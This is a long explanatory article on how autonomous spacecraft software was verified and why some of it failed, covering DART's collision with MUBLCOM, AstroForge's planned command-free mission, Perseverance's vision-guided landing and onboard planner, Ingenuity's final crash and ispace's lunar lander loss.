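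The wrong velocity reading came from a known bug that the team had never fixed. A poorly documented change had made the software use the receiver's velocity output after every reset, and only then, but most of the team thought the software never used it. The people testing the receiver therefore saw no need to correct the error, and those modelling it saw no need to include the error in the simulator. The simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly, so preflight simulations could not reveal the problem.

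The requirements allowed the velocity reading to be off by up to 2 metres per second, so the software should have coped with an error of 0.6 metres per second, but it could not. This was a failure of verification, which engineers could have looked for by testing the software with velocity errors within the permitted range.

Scott Croomes, the NASA engineer who led the investigation, told reporters that there was "not one single cause". SpaceNews reported that he compared the errors to the parts of a gun, which would not have fired if any one part had been missing. DART's navigation depended on several separate checks, and each missed something.

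### The missed waypoint and the collision

The close-range sensor could have measured the distance to MUBLCOM accurately, but DART's software would use those measurements only after the spacecraft had passed through a waypoint 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the waypoint, an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, by less than two metres.

This rule was circular because DART needed accurate navigation to reach the sphere but could get the measurements for it only after reaching the sphere. NASA blames inadequate design review and a failure to anticipate navigation errors.

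The sensor continued to supply the direction to MUBLCOM with increasing accuracy, so DART steered straight at the satellite without accurate information about its distance. DART might have missed if the direction had been less accurate.

The collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact. DART was moving towards MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second when they collided. At that speed, a spacecraft covers about 125 metres in that time, so the function probably activated early enough to help. It could not take effective action because its figures for distance and speed were wrong. At the moment of collision, DART's software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 metres per second.

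DART began its retirement manoeuvres 3 minutes 49 seconds after the collision, when its software calculated that its manoeuvring fuel, pressurised nitrogen, had reached the lower limit. This calculation was also wrong, because about 30 percent of the fuel remained. Investigators calculated that the remaining fuel would have extended the mission by only a few minutes, even without the collision.

MUBLCOM's computer reset itself after the impact, and the satellite resumed operating, apparently without significant damage. The collision raised its orbit, by between 5.5 and 9.5 kilometres according to FlightGlobal. DART met 11 of its 27 objectives at least partly, but none of the 14 for the close approach. NASA describes the other phases as completely successful, which is hard to reconcile with DART meeting at most 11 of the 13 objectives outside the close approach.

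### Why the ground could only watch

Operators noticed a navigation problem while DART was still far from MUBLCOM. At the end of the rendezvous phase, the spacecraft was about 40 kilometres behind and 7.5 kilometres below the satellite. When DART left that orbit, operators saw that it was using much more fuel than planned and realised that the mission would probably end early.

They could not intervene because Orbital had built DART without a way to receive commands. NASA says the project considered this "philosophically consistent" with demonstrating autonomy. That is a weak reason, because an unused receiver would not have made the demonstration less convincing, and the Remote Agent had flown six years earlier with a command that could shut it down.

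Even with a command link, operators might not have prevented the collision. They did not know at the time that DART had hit MUBLCOM, and they would have had little chance of stopping it manually in the last 83 seconds. Their best opportunity came hours earlier, when DART could have coasted in its lower orbit while engineers investigated the navigation problem. But with only 24 hours planned for the whole mission, they might not have treated that problem as a reason to stop.

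### Safeguards that share inputs with what they guard

DART's collision avoidance failed because it used the same navigation data as the guidance system it was supposed to correct. When the data were wrong, the guidance system steered DART into danger and collision avoidance could not prevent the collision.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that guidance fails on one approach in 100, and that collision avoidance also fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together on

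0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one approach in 10,000.

Now suppose that half of the guidance failures come from bad navigation data, which always disable collision avoidance too. The chance that both fail becomes

0.005 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005, or about one approach in 200.

The safeguard now prevents only about half of the accidents it was meant to prevent. Improving its software would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared data.

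In run-time assurance, a proof that the monitor works usually shows only that it responds correctly to the inputs it receives. A monitor proven correct in this way could still let a spacecraft crash if its inputs are wrong. Adding a second sensor doesn't solve the problem if it has the same bug as the first.

DART's analysts overlooked this partly because they concentrated on the complete loss of navigation components. Software can easily detect that a receiver has stopped sending data, but a velocity that is wrong by 0.6 metres per second looks like an ordinary reading. The investigators recommended that analysts also consider components that still work, but badly, and that future spacecraft making autonomous approaches have collision-avoidance sensing "completely independent" of their main navigation sensors.

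### What the investigators blamed

DART began as a cheap experiment. eoPortal's *DART* records that Orbital proposed it in 2001 as a Class D flight, the most risk-tolerant category on NASA's payload scale, which is separate from its software classes. NASA set broad requirements, left most of the detailed design to the company, and bought only the resulting data. The cost rose from a proposed $47 million to a final $110 million.

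NASA first saw DART as useful for supplying the International Space Station, then gave it a more important role as the first flight demonstration for its new plan to explore the Moon and Mars. The agency became much less willing to accept failure, but DART's design still could not tolerate a single fault. The investigators recommended that managers regularly review whether a project's risk classification still fits its purpose.

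Several groups could have caught the errors. The design team lacked experience and rejected expert advice because it thought following it would be risky. NASA's own team oversaw the contractor, but managers ruled that examining raw test data and independently testing some components were outside the team's scope. The contractor's internal reviewers did not notice that the waypoint was too small. Project staff also communicated too little with a foreign supplier because they believed export controls prohibited fuller communication.

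For complex, important missions, the investigators wanted NASA to use this kind of loosely specified contract only for early concepts. NASA headquarters disagreed, arguing that the contracts can work for flight experiments with proper peer review and management. The two positions are similar in practice, since DART lacked both. NASA's safety office instead said the project had failed to follow existing engineering rules, and proposed independent audits of projects' compliance. If the safety office was right, stricter rules alone would have done little to help DART.

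The investigators' most useful recommendation for other autonomous systems is probably that engineers should check the simulation models they use to validate flight software as rigorously as the software itself. DART's simulator modeled a perfect receiver, unlike the real one, and correcting another error in the simulator led engineers to choose the gain that kept the resets going.

### AstroForge's plan to send no commands

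AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company founded in 2022, plans to fly a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027 without sending it any commands after it separates from the rocket. The company says this would be the first complete mission flown that way (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). DART attempted the same thing in 2005, so Autonomy-1 would be the first only if it finishes its mission.

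Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, a French news report, says that an AI model called Solo will monitor nearly 2,500 sensors, look for anomalies and decide what to do next. Solo works on top of AstroForge's conventional flight software, which follows fixed rules based on physics. Autonomy-1 will also operate COMPASS, an instrument from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for studying the Sun, and send its data to Earth.

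If the radio link only sends data, Autonomy-1 may have no command receiver. AstroForge could also install a receiver and leave it unused, which would demonstrate the same thing with less risk.

The company's reasons are mainly about cost. It told Clubic that deep-space missions have limited communications and need expensive ground stations and specialist teams, and that this way of operating becomes harder to sustain as the number of spacecraft grows. Clubic cites OSIRIS-REx, a NASA asteroid mission on which about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts. These are good reasons to design spacecraft that need fewer commands, but much weaker reasons to make commands impossible, since most of the savings come from not having people operate the spacecraft day to day.

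Autonomy-1 has an easier task than DART in one respect. The launch tracker Space Launch Now lists its destination as low Earth orbit and describes a test of the spacecraft's functions, with no approach to another satellite. The most likely result of a failure is therefore the loss of the spacecraft and NASA's instrument.

DART's problem with shared inputs could still arise. If Solo and the conventional flight software rely on the same faulty sensor, the flight software may not detect that Solo has made a bad decision. Gialich's *Flight Software at AstroForge*, a company article from October 2025, gives one measure of successful flight software as providing operators with clear information they can act on. On Autonomy-1, operators will be able to learn from that information but not use it to save the spacecraft.

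### What a flight in shadow mode can show

AstroForge plans to try Solo first on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft bound for a near-Earth asteroid. Solo will run in shadow mode, analysing live data and proposing decisions that do not take effect. Engineers will keep control and can compare Solo's proposals with their own decisions.

Such a flight can show how Solo handles real sensor noise, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it misses problems that engineers notice. Even in shadow mode, with the software never firing a thruster, it would probably have exposed DART's resets, because the resets came from an error in the real receiver that the simulator lacked.

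Shadow mode cannot show what would have happened if the spacecraft had followed the software's decisions. If Solo proposes turning off a heater and the engineers leave it on, every later temperature reading reflects the engineers' choice, so the test never shows how Solo would respond to the results of its own. DART missed its waypoint and hit MUBLCOM after a long series of thruster firings, each of which changed its path. A flight in shadow mode would not have reproduced that sequence.

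A flight without serious mistakes also provides little evidence about rare ones. If Solo made none in 90 days, the 3/T bound would still allow a rate of one every 30 days, at 95 percent confidence. Even that bound would apply only to similar conditions. DeepSpace-2 is going into deep space, whereas Autonomy-1 is due to orbit the Earth, normally passing in and out of sunlight many times a day.

Engineers can test safeguards in the same way. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) let a neural network control a satellite while the systems designed to override it ran in shadow mode, without being able to act. Such a test shows when the safeguards would have stepped in, but not whether they would have recovered the satellite.

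Neither AstroForge spacecraft had flown by late September 2026. The company finished assembling DeepSpace-2 in June and was about to begin environmental tests, according to ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*. DeepSpace-2 is due to launch late in 2026 on the Falcon 9 rocket carrying Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar lander. Clubic says the spacecraft will photograph an asteroid and may try to land. AstroForge's previous spacecraft, Odin, failed in February 2025. Autonomy-1 is to fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. Space Launch Now still lists that launch's status as "To Be Determined". If Nova is ready before DeepSpace-2 has returned enough data, AstroForge will have to choose between delaying Autonomy-1 and flying Solo with less evidence than it planned.

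## Landing by camera on Mars, and the last flight of Ingenuity

When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars on 18 February 2021, no command from Earth could have arrived in time to guide it. The spacecraft worked out its position by comparing camera images with a map, and set the rover down 5 metres from the point its software had selected. Perseverance carried a small helicopter, Ingenuity, that also navigated by camera. The last of its 72 flights ended in a crash in January 2024, over sand too featureless for its navigation software.

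### Seven minutes of descent, eleven minutes of delay

On landing day, a radio signal took 11 minutes 22 seconds to travel from Mars to Earth, according to JPL. The spacecraft entered the top of the atmosphere at about 19,500 kilometres per hour and came to a stop on the ground about seven minutes later. By the time controllers learned that it had entered the atmosphere, the rover had been on the surface for more than four minutes. A command sent at that moment would have reached Mars almost 16 minutes after the landing.

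An orbiter relayed detailed data during the descent, so engineers could follow it with a delay, but the spacecraft made every decision itself, including when to open the parachute. The software waited until the spacecraft was at the right distance from its target, about four minutes after entry. This helped NASA aim for a landing area a tenth the size of the Curiosity rover's in 2012.

Even that smaller area, in Jezero Crater, had cliffs, rocks and dune fields from which a rover could not escape, according to Zheng, Shamah and colleagues (2022) in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. NASA had originally considered the site too hazardous. To land there, the spacecraft had to determine its position and steer to a safe spot, a technique called terrain-relative navigation.

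### Matching the ground to a map

Mars has no GPS, so a descending spacecraft estimates its position with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. The software adds up these measurements from the last known position, and small errors accumulate. In the slides *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, Johnson (2021), the engineer who led work on the system, says it had to remove a position error of up to 3.2 kilometres.

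The Lander Vision System consisted of a downward-facing camera and a dedicated computer. It worked between altitudes of about 4.2 and 2.2 kilometres, which gave it 17 to 33 seconds at the descent speeds it could handle (60 to 115 metres per second).

The camera took about one picture a second. The software used the spacecraft's altitude and tilt to redraw each picture at the map's scale and orientation. It then picked out small square patches, slid each one across the map, and scored how well the pattern of light and dark matched at every position. The position with the highest score was the likely location.

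JPL's *Terrain Relative Navigation* describes two rounds of matching. In the first, the software found a rough position by matching 15 patches from three pictures with a map whose pixels each covered 12 metres. Each patch was 128 pixels wide, or about 1.5 kilometres, and the software searched an area about 12 kilometres wide. In the second round, it matched up to 150 patches per picture with a map at 6 metres per pixel. These patches were only 90 metres wide, and the software searched for each in an area 600 metres wide. The smaller search area saved time and left fewer places for a false match.

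Some matches were still wrong, since one stretch of Mars can look like another. The software discarded matches that did not fit. It combined the rest with the inertial measurements in an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that weights each source by its expected error. The inertial unit took 200 measurements a second to track the motion between pictures, and the pictures kept its errors from building up. The system was supposed to bring the position error below 40 metres within 10 seconds.

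The rover's main computer then chose where to land, at about the time the rover dropped away from its parachute. It used the latest position and a hazard map on which engineers had marked safe points, and selected the safest one that the spacecraft could reach with its remaining fuel. It could move the touchdown point by up to 600 metres. People had identified the hazards from orbital pictures before launch, or inferred them where the pictures were not sharp enough. The camera did not detect rocks, so the safety of the chosen point depended on the accuracy of the map.

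SpaceNews reported that Perseverance landed about 1.7 kilometres from the centre of the landing zone. That was acceptable because the software could choose any safe point within reach. The test of the navigation is how close the rover landed to the chosen point. It landed 5 metres away, within the required 60 metres.

### Testing a landing in pieces

*Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that engineers could not test the whole landing as the spacecraft would fly it, so they tested it in pieces. In the laboratory, they exposed the hardware to vacuum, vibration and extreme temperatures, and ran complete landing sequences on it. They used simulations to cover a wide range of conditions, and flights on Earth to check whether the simulations were realistic.

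The team first flew the vision system on helicopters, which carried it over varied ground but could not copy the fast, steep descent of a Mars landing. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) explains that the team therefore flew it twice in 2014 on Xombie, a small rocket that took off and landed vertically in the Mojave Desert. During the descent, the system guided Xombie onto a new path around hazards to a safe spot. These flights helped persuade NASA to accept the system for the mission. In 2019, a copy of the final version flew on a helicopter over Death Valley.

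NASA states that engineers ran thousands of Monte Carlo simulations of landings "in all possible landing conditions". In practice, these were the conditions engineers thought to include, such as strong wind or unusually bright or dark scenes. In a comparable study for another Mars lander, engineers simulated 8,001 landings at each of four levels of dust, and all but one succeeded. By the 3/n bound, 8,001 successes in a row put the chance of failure in the simulator below about one in 2,700.

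Johnson also lists the conditions in which the vision system could work:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tilt away from straight down | Less than 45° |
| Rotation | Less than 50° per second |
| Horizontal speed | Less than 70 m/s |
| Vertical speed | 60 to 115 m/s |
| Slope of the ground | Less than 15° |
| Height differences in the terrain | Less than 150 m |
| Height of the Sun above the horizon | 25° to 55° |
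| Compass direction of the Sun | 240° to 310° |
| Appearance entropy | More than 4 |

Appearance entropy measures how varied the ground looks. In the usual definition, p is the fraction of pixels with a given shade of grey, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over all the shades. A uniformly grey picture scores 0. One with 16 equally common shades scores log₂ 16 = 4, so the limit excludes very bland ground.

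Engineers could check about half of these conditions long before the landing because it would happen only once, at a chosen place and time. They could calculate the slopes, height differences and entropy from the map, and the Sun's position from the known time of arrival.

The map itself could also be wrong. Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, divide the 60-metre allowance between errors in locating the target, including errors in the map, errors that built up after the last camera position, and errors in following the planned path. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine by squares. If they were independent here, a 40-metre error in the camera position would leave room for

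√(60² − 40²) ≈ 45 metres

from everything else.

If the vision system had failed, the spacecraft would have landed without it. Johnson's slides describe a simple connection that "does no harm" to the landing system NASA had already used for Curiosity. The rover would have come down in an area full of hazards without steering around them, so NASA would have been relying on luck to miss them, but this was much better than shutting down in mid-air. A wrong position would probably have been about as bad as none, because the spacecraft would have flown to a point up to 600 metres away that was not the safe one on its map.

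Before the landing, Chen and colleagues predicted an error of 33 metres. When they repeated the analysis afterwards, they got 8.53 metres or less, close to the 5 metres measured from images. They conclude that their method and simulations were sound. A single landing is weak evidence for this, since a prediction that was far too pessimistic would also have passed. JPL makes a more specific argument, that an error of only 5 metres would have been impossible if the map had been badly distorted near the landing site.

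Comparing individual parts of a simulation with flight data can reveal errors that cancelled out in the final result. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) began doing this for POST2, the mission's main landing simulator. NASA had used POST2 for Mars landings since Pathfinder in the 1990s, so any improvement would help later missions.

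### How Ingenuity found its way

NASA built Ingenuity to show that a helicopter could fly in the thin Martian air, and planned at most five flights over 30 days. Operators planned each flight in advance, and the helicopter then had to fly and land by itself.

Ingenuity's navigation software, MAVeN, navigated without a map. It estimated the helicopter's motion from inertial measurements, predicted where rocks and other features from earlier pictures should appear in the next one, and searched for them there. According to NASA, it used the difference between the predicted and actual locations to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, velocity and orientation.

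*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, a paper from before the mission, describes tests in various facilities. Engineers also took a copy of the helicopter into the field to measure the accuracy of the MAVeN navigation algorithm. According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024), MAVeN's orientation estimates drifted by about 1.5 degrees after 120 seconds of flight.

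Ingenuity had already survived a serious navigation problem on its sixth flight, in May 2021, when a glitch occurred about 54 seconds after take-off. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* reports that the helicopter landed safely because the software stopped using the camera just before touchdown. JPL had included that rule because it feared that dust from the rotors would hide the ground, not because it expected this kind of glitch. However, a landing without the camera still needs a good estimate of velocity to start from.

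### Flights 70 to 72

By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached a part of Jezero Crater covered with steep, smooth sand ripples. The team's chief engineer told SpaceNews that the navigation system was starting to have problems on flight 70, though it had behaved similarly on earlier flights. On flight 71, navigation problems triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity hit the ground at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but did not appear to be damaged.

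The emergency response had a weakness like that of DART's collision avoidance. When a helicopter's navigation is failing, the safest response is usually to land, but a gentle landing depends on a velocity estimate from that same navigation system.

Flight 72, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to help operators find out where the helicopter was. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the main account of the flight, summarises an inquiry by JPL and AeroVironment, a company that helped design Ingenuity. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and took pictures. It started down 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, Ingenuity was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

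A rough calculation shows why 12 seconds without good camera data matters. When a helicopter hovers, the force from its rotors balances gravity. If the software misjudges the tilt by a small angle θ, in radians, it misjudges the sideways acceleration by about gθ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds without a correction, the velocity error is

gθt.

On Mars, g is about 3.7 metres per second squared. An error of 0.011 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, would therefore grow in 12 seconds to

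3.7 × 0.011 × 12 ≈ 0.5 metres per second,

which is all the horizontal speed the design allowed. False matches between features could have added much larger errors.

In the investigators' most likely scenario, Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple while moving sideways too fast. The impact made it pitch and roll so suddenly that the load on the spinning blades exceeded their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotors then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off, and the demand for power rose until communications failed. The similar breaks on all four blades suggested that bending had broken them, not a strike against the ground as the team had first thought.

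The evidence for this sequence is limited because Ingenuity sent back little data from the landing. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, said that several scenarios fitted the data. Built-up fatigue, or unseen damage from flight 71, may have weakened the blades enough that they broke just before touchdown. The investigators are more certain about the navigation, because data from the flight show when the software ran short of features.

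### Was this a failure of verification?

Ingenuity's navigation software probably met its requirement, which was to estimate velocity well enough for a gentle landing over flat, pebbly ground. It did that for dozens of flights. NASA states that the navigation system was not designed for the featureless terrain where it failed. The original validation was adequate for the mission NASA had planned, but NASA then used the helicopter for almost three years, over ground that the plan did not include.

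A long record of success could not make up for this. If Ingenuity's first 70 flights count as 70 landings without serious damage, the 3/n bound puts the chance of a damaging landing below about 4 percent per flight. That figure applies only to terrain similar to what Ingenuity had already crossed. The next two flights, over the ripples, both ended in hard landings.

The team knew it was taking risks. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, the head of AeroVironment's team recalls asking colleagues, about 60 flights into the mission, whether to retire the helicopter safely or keep attempting harder flights until it failed. The overwhelming majority wanted to continue, since NASA had built Ingenuity to learn about flying on Mars. That was a reasonable choice for a cheap experiment that had far outlived its planned mission.

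Still, engineers could have learned more about the danger beforehand. *Researchers Test Mars Drone Software in Death Valley* describes a later project that tested new navigation software for future helicopters over the barren Dumont Dunes. Similar flights with a copy of Ingenuity's system could have shown roughly how bland the ground could be before tracking failed. The Lander Vision System had such a numerical limit, and operators could have used one to choose Ingenuity's routes or at least to judge the risk of each flight.

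### The altitude reading that ispace's lander rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, after moving the landing site from Lacus Somniorum, a flat plain, to Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide. The lander's software had a filter that rejected altitude readings too far from its own estimate, in case the altimeter broke.

According to the company's inquiry, published a month after the crash (ispace, 2023), the lander's measured altitude rose sharply when it crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the crater's rim. The reading was correct, but the filter treated it as a fault and stopped the software from using the altimeter from then on.

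Without the altimeter, the software could not correct its estimate. It calculated that the lander had reached the surface when it was still about 5 kilometres up. The cliff accounts for only about 3 of those kilometres, so the estimate had probably drifted too, or the terrain had kept sloping down. The lander kept descending at less than 1 metre per second until it ran out of fuel. A fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 130 metres per second.

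A filter of this kind can be useful, as it was when the Lander Vision System rejected false matches. But that system could compare many landmarks with one another, whereas ispace's filter compared the altimeter with an estimate that was wrong. When only two sources disagree, the size of the disagreement is not enough to determine which one is wrong. Software can reduce the danger by using a rejected sensor again if its later readings are consistent, or by checking it against a different kind of sensor.

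ispace blames its testing as well as the filter. It changed its landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Mehta writes in the lunar exploration newsletter *Moon Monday #129* that ispace chose the final site only a month before the launch in December 2022. The company's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, gave that as the reason testing had missed the problem. "This is not a hardware failure," he said, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash finds investigation*.

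As with Ingenuity, software that had worked in one kind of terrain failed in another. The ispace failure would have been easier to prevent, because the company had a simulator that used real lunar terrain and knew the new route before launch. A simulated landing along that route would have crossed the same cliff and probably shown the filter rejecting the altimeter's readings while engineers could still change the software.

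## Perseverance's onboard planner

Perseverance has to get through every sol, or Martian day, on a small supply of energy. Since 5 October 2023 it has largely managed this by itself, using an Onboard Planner that decides when the rover wakes up, heats its equipment, carries out each activity and goes back to sleep. People on Earth still choose the activities and set limits on when they may happen. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run the rover for 656 sols, and that no fault in it had made operators return to the old way of working.

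The planner's developers call it artificial intelligence, but only in the older sense of the term. Programmers wrote its rules by hand, as they did for the Remote Agent, and it has no learned components. JPL began work on it in 2016 and hoped to use it 90 days after landing, but did not do so until more than two and a half years after landing. JPL named the whole system, including the ground tools, Simple Planner. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) explains that the planner targets only the largest sources of waste and does not look for the best possible schedule.

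### From a timetable to a list with limits

Before October 2023, operators gave every activity a fixed start time. They could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they planned for the worst case and added a margin. An activity that finished early left the rover awake but idle. Perseverance uses more power when awake than its nuclear generator supplies, so waiting drained the battery.

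Pessimistic forecasts also kept activities out of the plan. For example, operators of the older Curiosity rover once dropped a sample-handling step and cut back weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*).

Operators now send a list of activities. For each one, they state the expected duration and energy use, when it may start, any activities that must finish first, and whether it is mandatory or optional. They also set the lowest charge the battery may reach. The planner works within these limits and cannot change what an activity consists of.

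The planner also schedules heating. Motors and instruments must be warm before the rover uses them, and warming them takes longer in the morning cold. Two activities that use the same equipment can share the heat if they run close together.

As an invented example, suppose operators expect the drive motors to warm up between 10:00 and 11:00, a drive to take two hours, and photographs to take half an hour. They leave a half-hour margin after the drive, so the photographs start at 13:30 and the rover goes to sleep at 14:00. The motors actually warm up in 40 minutes and the drive takes 90 minutes. With a fixed timetable, the rover waits 20 minutes to start driving, finishes at 12:30, waits another hour to take its photographs, and still goes to sleep at 14:00. With the planner, it starts driving at 10:40, finishes at 12:10, takes its photographs and goes to sleep at 12:40. It sleeps for the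 80 minutes saved while its battery recharges. The planner can do this only if the operators have allowed photographs that early.

Moffi and colleagues report a larger energy saving on sols 942 and 947, when Perseverance failed to collect rock samples. The planner switched the rover off after each failure instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the timetable. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, and let the rover try again on the next sol without first spending a sol recharging.

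### How it builds a schedule

The planner consists of a scheduler, which works out a timetable, and a controller, which carries it out. Each time the scheduler runs, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the battery charge, the temperatures and the status of each activity.
2. It takes an activity from the list and starts with all the times at which the operators allow it.
3. It removes any time at which the activity would draw too much power, run the battery too low, clash with another activity or start before something it depends on.
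4. It picks one of the remaining times, adds any heating and waking the activity needs, and moves on to the next activity.

Perseverance's scheduler never goes back to change an earlier choice. Suppose activities A and B each take an hour and need the same camera. A may start at 10:00 or 11:00, but B may start only at 10:00. If the scheduler places A first, at 10:00, it cannot fit B in. A scheduler that could backtrack would move A to 11:00 and fit in both. The Remote Agent's planner did backtrack, but was much slower. Because Perseverance's scheduler doesn't, it can produce a schedule in seconds, but it misses some good ones. Operators can partly make up for this because they know the order in which it considers activities.

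According to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), the events that make the scheduler run again include a new plan, the rover waking up, an activity failing, and an activity ending much earlier or later than expected. A timer also triggers the scheduler about once an hour while the rover is awake.

The controller handles smaller changes, so a drive that ends two minutes early does not require a whole new schedule. About once a second, it checks whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it. If the delay grows too long, it cancels the activity, which triggers the scheduler.

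The division of labour saves computing time, which is scarce. Perseverance's RAD750 processor carries out about 133 million instructions a second, and some 90 software tasks share it. The scheduler would hold up other tasks if its priority were too high, and take too long to be useful if its priority were too low. JPL gave it a middle priority, just above the software that steers the rover, and limited how often it could run. JPL aimed to keep each run below about 30 seconds, with 60 as the upper estimate. Gaines reports that runs averaged 6 seconds over the first year.

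Because the rover cannot pause for even a short scheduler run, the scheduler does not change activities due to start within a set period, called the commit window. A long window is safe but wastes time, because the scheduler cannot add new activities to it.

### Designing software that engineers can check

JPL's engineers worked out an upper bound on the number of steps in a scheduling run. Its fastest-growing term simplifies to

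(8 + 128(1 + p)³)n³,

where n is the number of activities and p accounts for the heating they need. With p fixed, doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight, and tripling it multiplies the term by 27. A plan that schedules quickly with ten activities could therefore take far too long with thirty. To prevent this, the planner considers only a limited number of activities at once and adds others from a reserve as it completes them.

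The analysis also led the team to replace part of the algorithm. The scheduler must calculate when to start heating a motor so that it is warm by a given time, such as 10:00. How long heating takes depends on the motor's initial temperature, which in turn depends on when heating starts. The original software used a root-finding routine, which makes a guess, checks it and tries again until the answer is close enough. It is not always possible to predict how many guesses the routine will need or whether it will ever stop.

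The team used a table instead. Suppose heating takes 90 minutes if it starts at 8:30 and 70 minutes if it starts at 9:00, so the motor is ready at 10:00 or 10:10. The table lists the starting time for each time at which the motor must be ready, and the scheduler looks it up. The answer is less exact, because the planner treats temperatures as constant within intervals of, for example, 15 minutes, but a lookup always takes the same time. Once every part of the scheduler had a limit on how long it could take, the engineers could prove that the scheduler always finishes.

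The team also dropped a feature that had worked in a prototype, which predicted how long each scheduling run would take and adjusted the commit window to match, so that short runs wasted less time. They decided that the gain did not justify the extra software and the work of checking it. Perseverance uses a fixed window, and the controller recovers some of the lost time by starting activities sooner when the scheduler finishes early.

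*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists other features that JPL wrote but will not switch on, such as pausing an activity for a radio session and aiming for a preferred time of day. In each case, the benefit to operators did not justify the testing, tools and training required. Projects often consider the effort of verification only after they have chosen a design, so JPL's use of it as a reason to choose a simpler design is probably the most transferable part of this work.

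The proof shows that the scheduler will produce an answer, but not that the schedule will be safe or sensible. It also doesn't cover how the scheduler and controller exchange information while running as separate tasks, the kind of interaction that caused the Remote Agent's deadlock. For those risks, JPL relied on code reviews, automatic tools that search programs for common errors, and tests.

JPL also limited the harm a bad schedule could do. The planner starts the same command sequences that operators would have used, and other software checks them for conflicts. It cannot move the rover's communication sessions, so it cannot accidentally leave the rover asleep during one. The monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also run beneath the planner, checking power, temperature and battery charge, and JPL added new ones for the battery and for errors in plans. These monitors would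 give less protection if they and the planner relied on the same faulty battery reading, much as DART's safeguard relied on shared navigation data. However, a parked rover can usually stop its activities and wait for help.

### Why typical scenarios were not enough

JPL began its test campaign in October 2021. The planner runs about 16 times a sol on average. Even if each run had only two possible outcomes, one plan could lead to 2^16, or 65,536, different sols, and each run actually has many more.

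NASA had faced a smaller version of this problem with Earth Observing One, a satellite that used an onboard planner called CASPER for more than 12 years, until 2017. Its testers started from the expected sequence of events, then varied the settings and how events unfolded. Reich and Chien say this was not sufficient for Perseverance, because the rover is much more complex than the satellite, surface conditions change more than those in orbit, and driving and drilling are less predictable than an orbiter's work. There are so many possible sols that testers could run hundreds of plausible ones without meeting a particular case, such as heating that continues while the rover falls asleep.

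The team therefore put most of its effort into functional tests, each aimed at one capability. These covered handovers between plans, energy management, heating, waking and shutdown, dependencies between activities, speed, and fault response. Testers changed simulated temperatures and heating tables to force the planner into unusual situations. Functional tests can miss faults that appear only when several capabilities interact, so the team also replayed real sols. By then, operators had run Perseverance for about 500 sols with fixed timetables, and the testers converted those plans into lists for the planner.

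They used four testbeds:

| Testbed | Planner software | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating, motors and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation test set | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission system testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Vehicle system testbed | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The team ran most of the formal tests on the workstation test set, which ran eight times as fast as real time and could skip idle periods and run several tests in parallel. Since a single case could cover several sols, the team wrote software to set up each test, run it and analyse the results. They used the vehicle system testbed, a full copy of the rover on Earth, for tests with real driving and photography.

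The campaign had 182 test cases and produced 59 problem reports. Reich and Chien counted six further anomalies in flight by early 2025. The tests therefore found about nine in ten of the problems known by then, but the number still undiscovered is unknown.

### Dropping the Monte Carlo tests

The team planned formal Monte Carlo tests but cancelled them. Reich and Chien write that real plans and flight data had made the tests unnecessary, but that the tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

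Real data do have an important advantage over a Monte Carlo simulation. Records from Mars show how much drives overrun, how temperatures vary, and whether long drives tend to happen on cold days, whereas an engineer who writes a simulation has to guess.

But 500 sols is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, so the records did not cover every season. They also came from a rover on a fixed timetable. A rover that uses the planner ends its sols with different battery charges and temperatures, so some later sols start from states that are not in the records. Random variation could have covered some of those states. It could also have given an estimate of how often the planner would drop an activity, which replays can do only if they are representative. Cancelling the tests was defensible mainly because a mistake would probably have lost an activity or a sol, and operators could go back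 to fixed timetables the next day.

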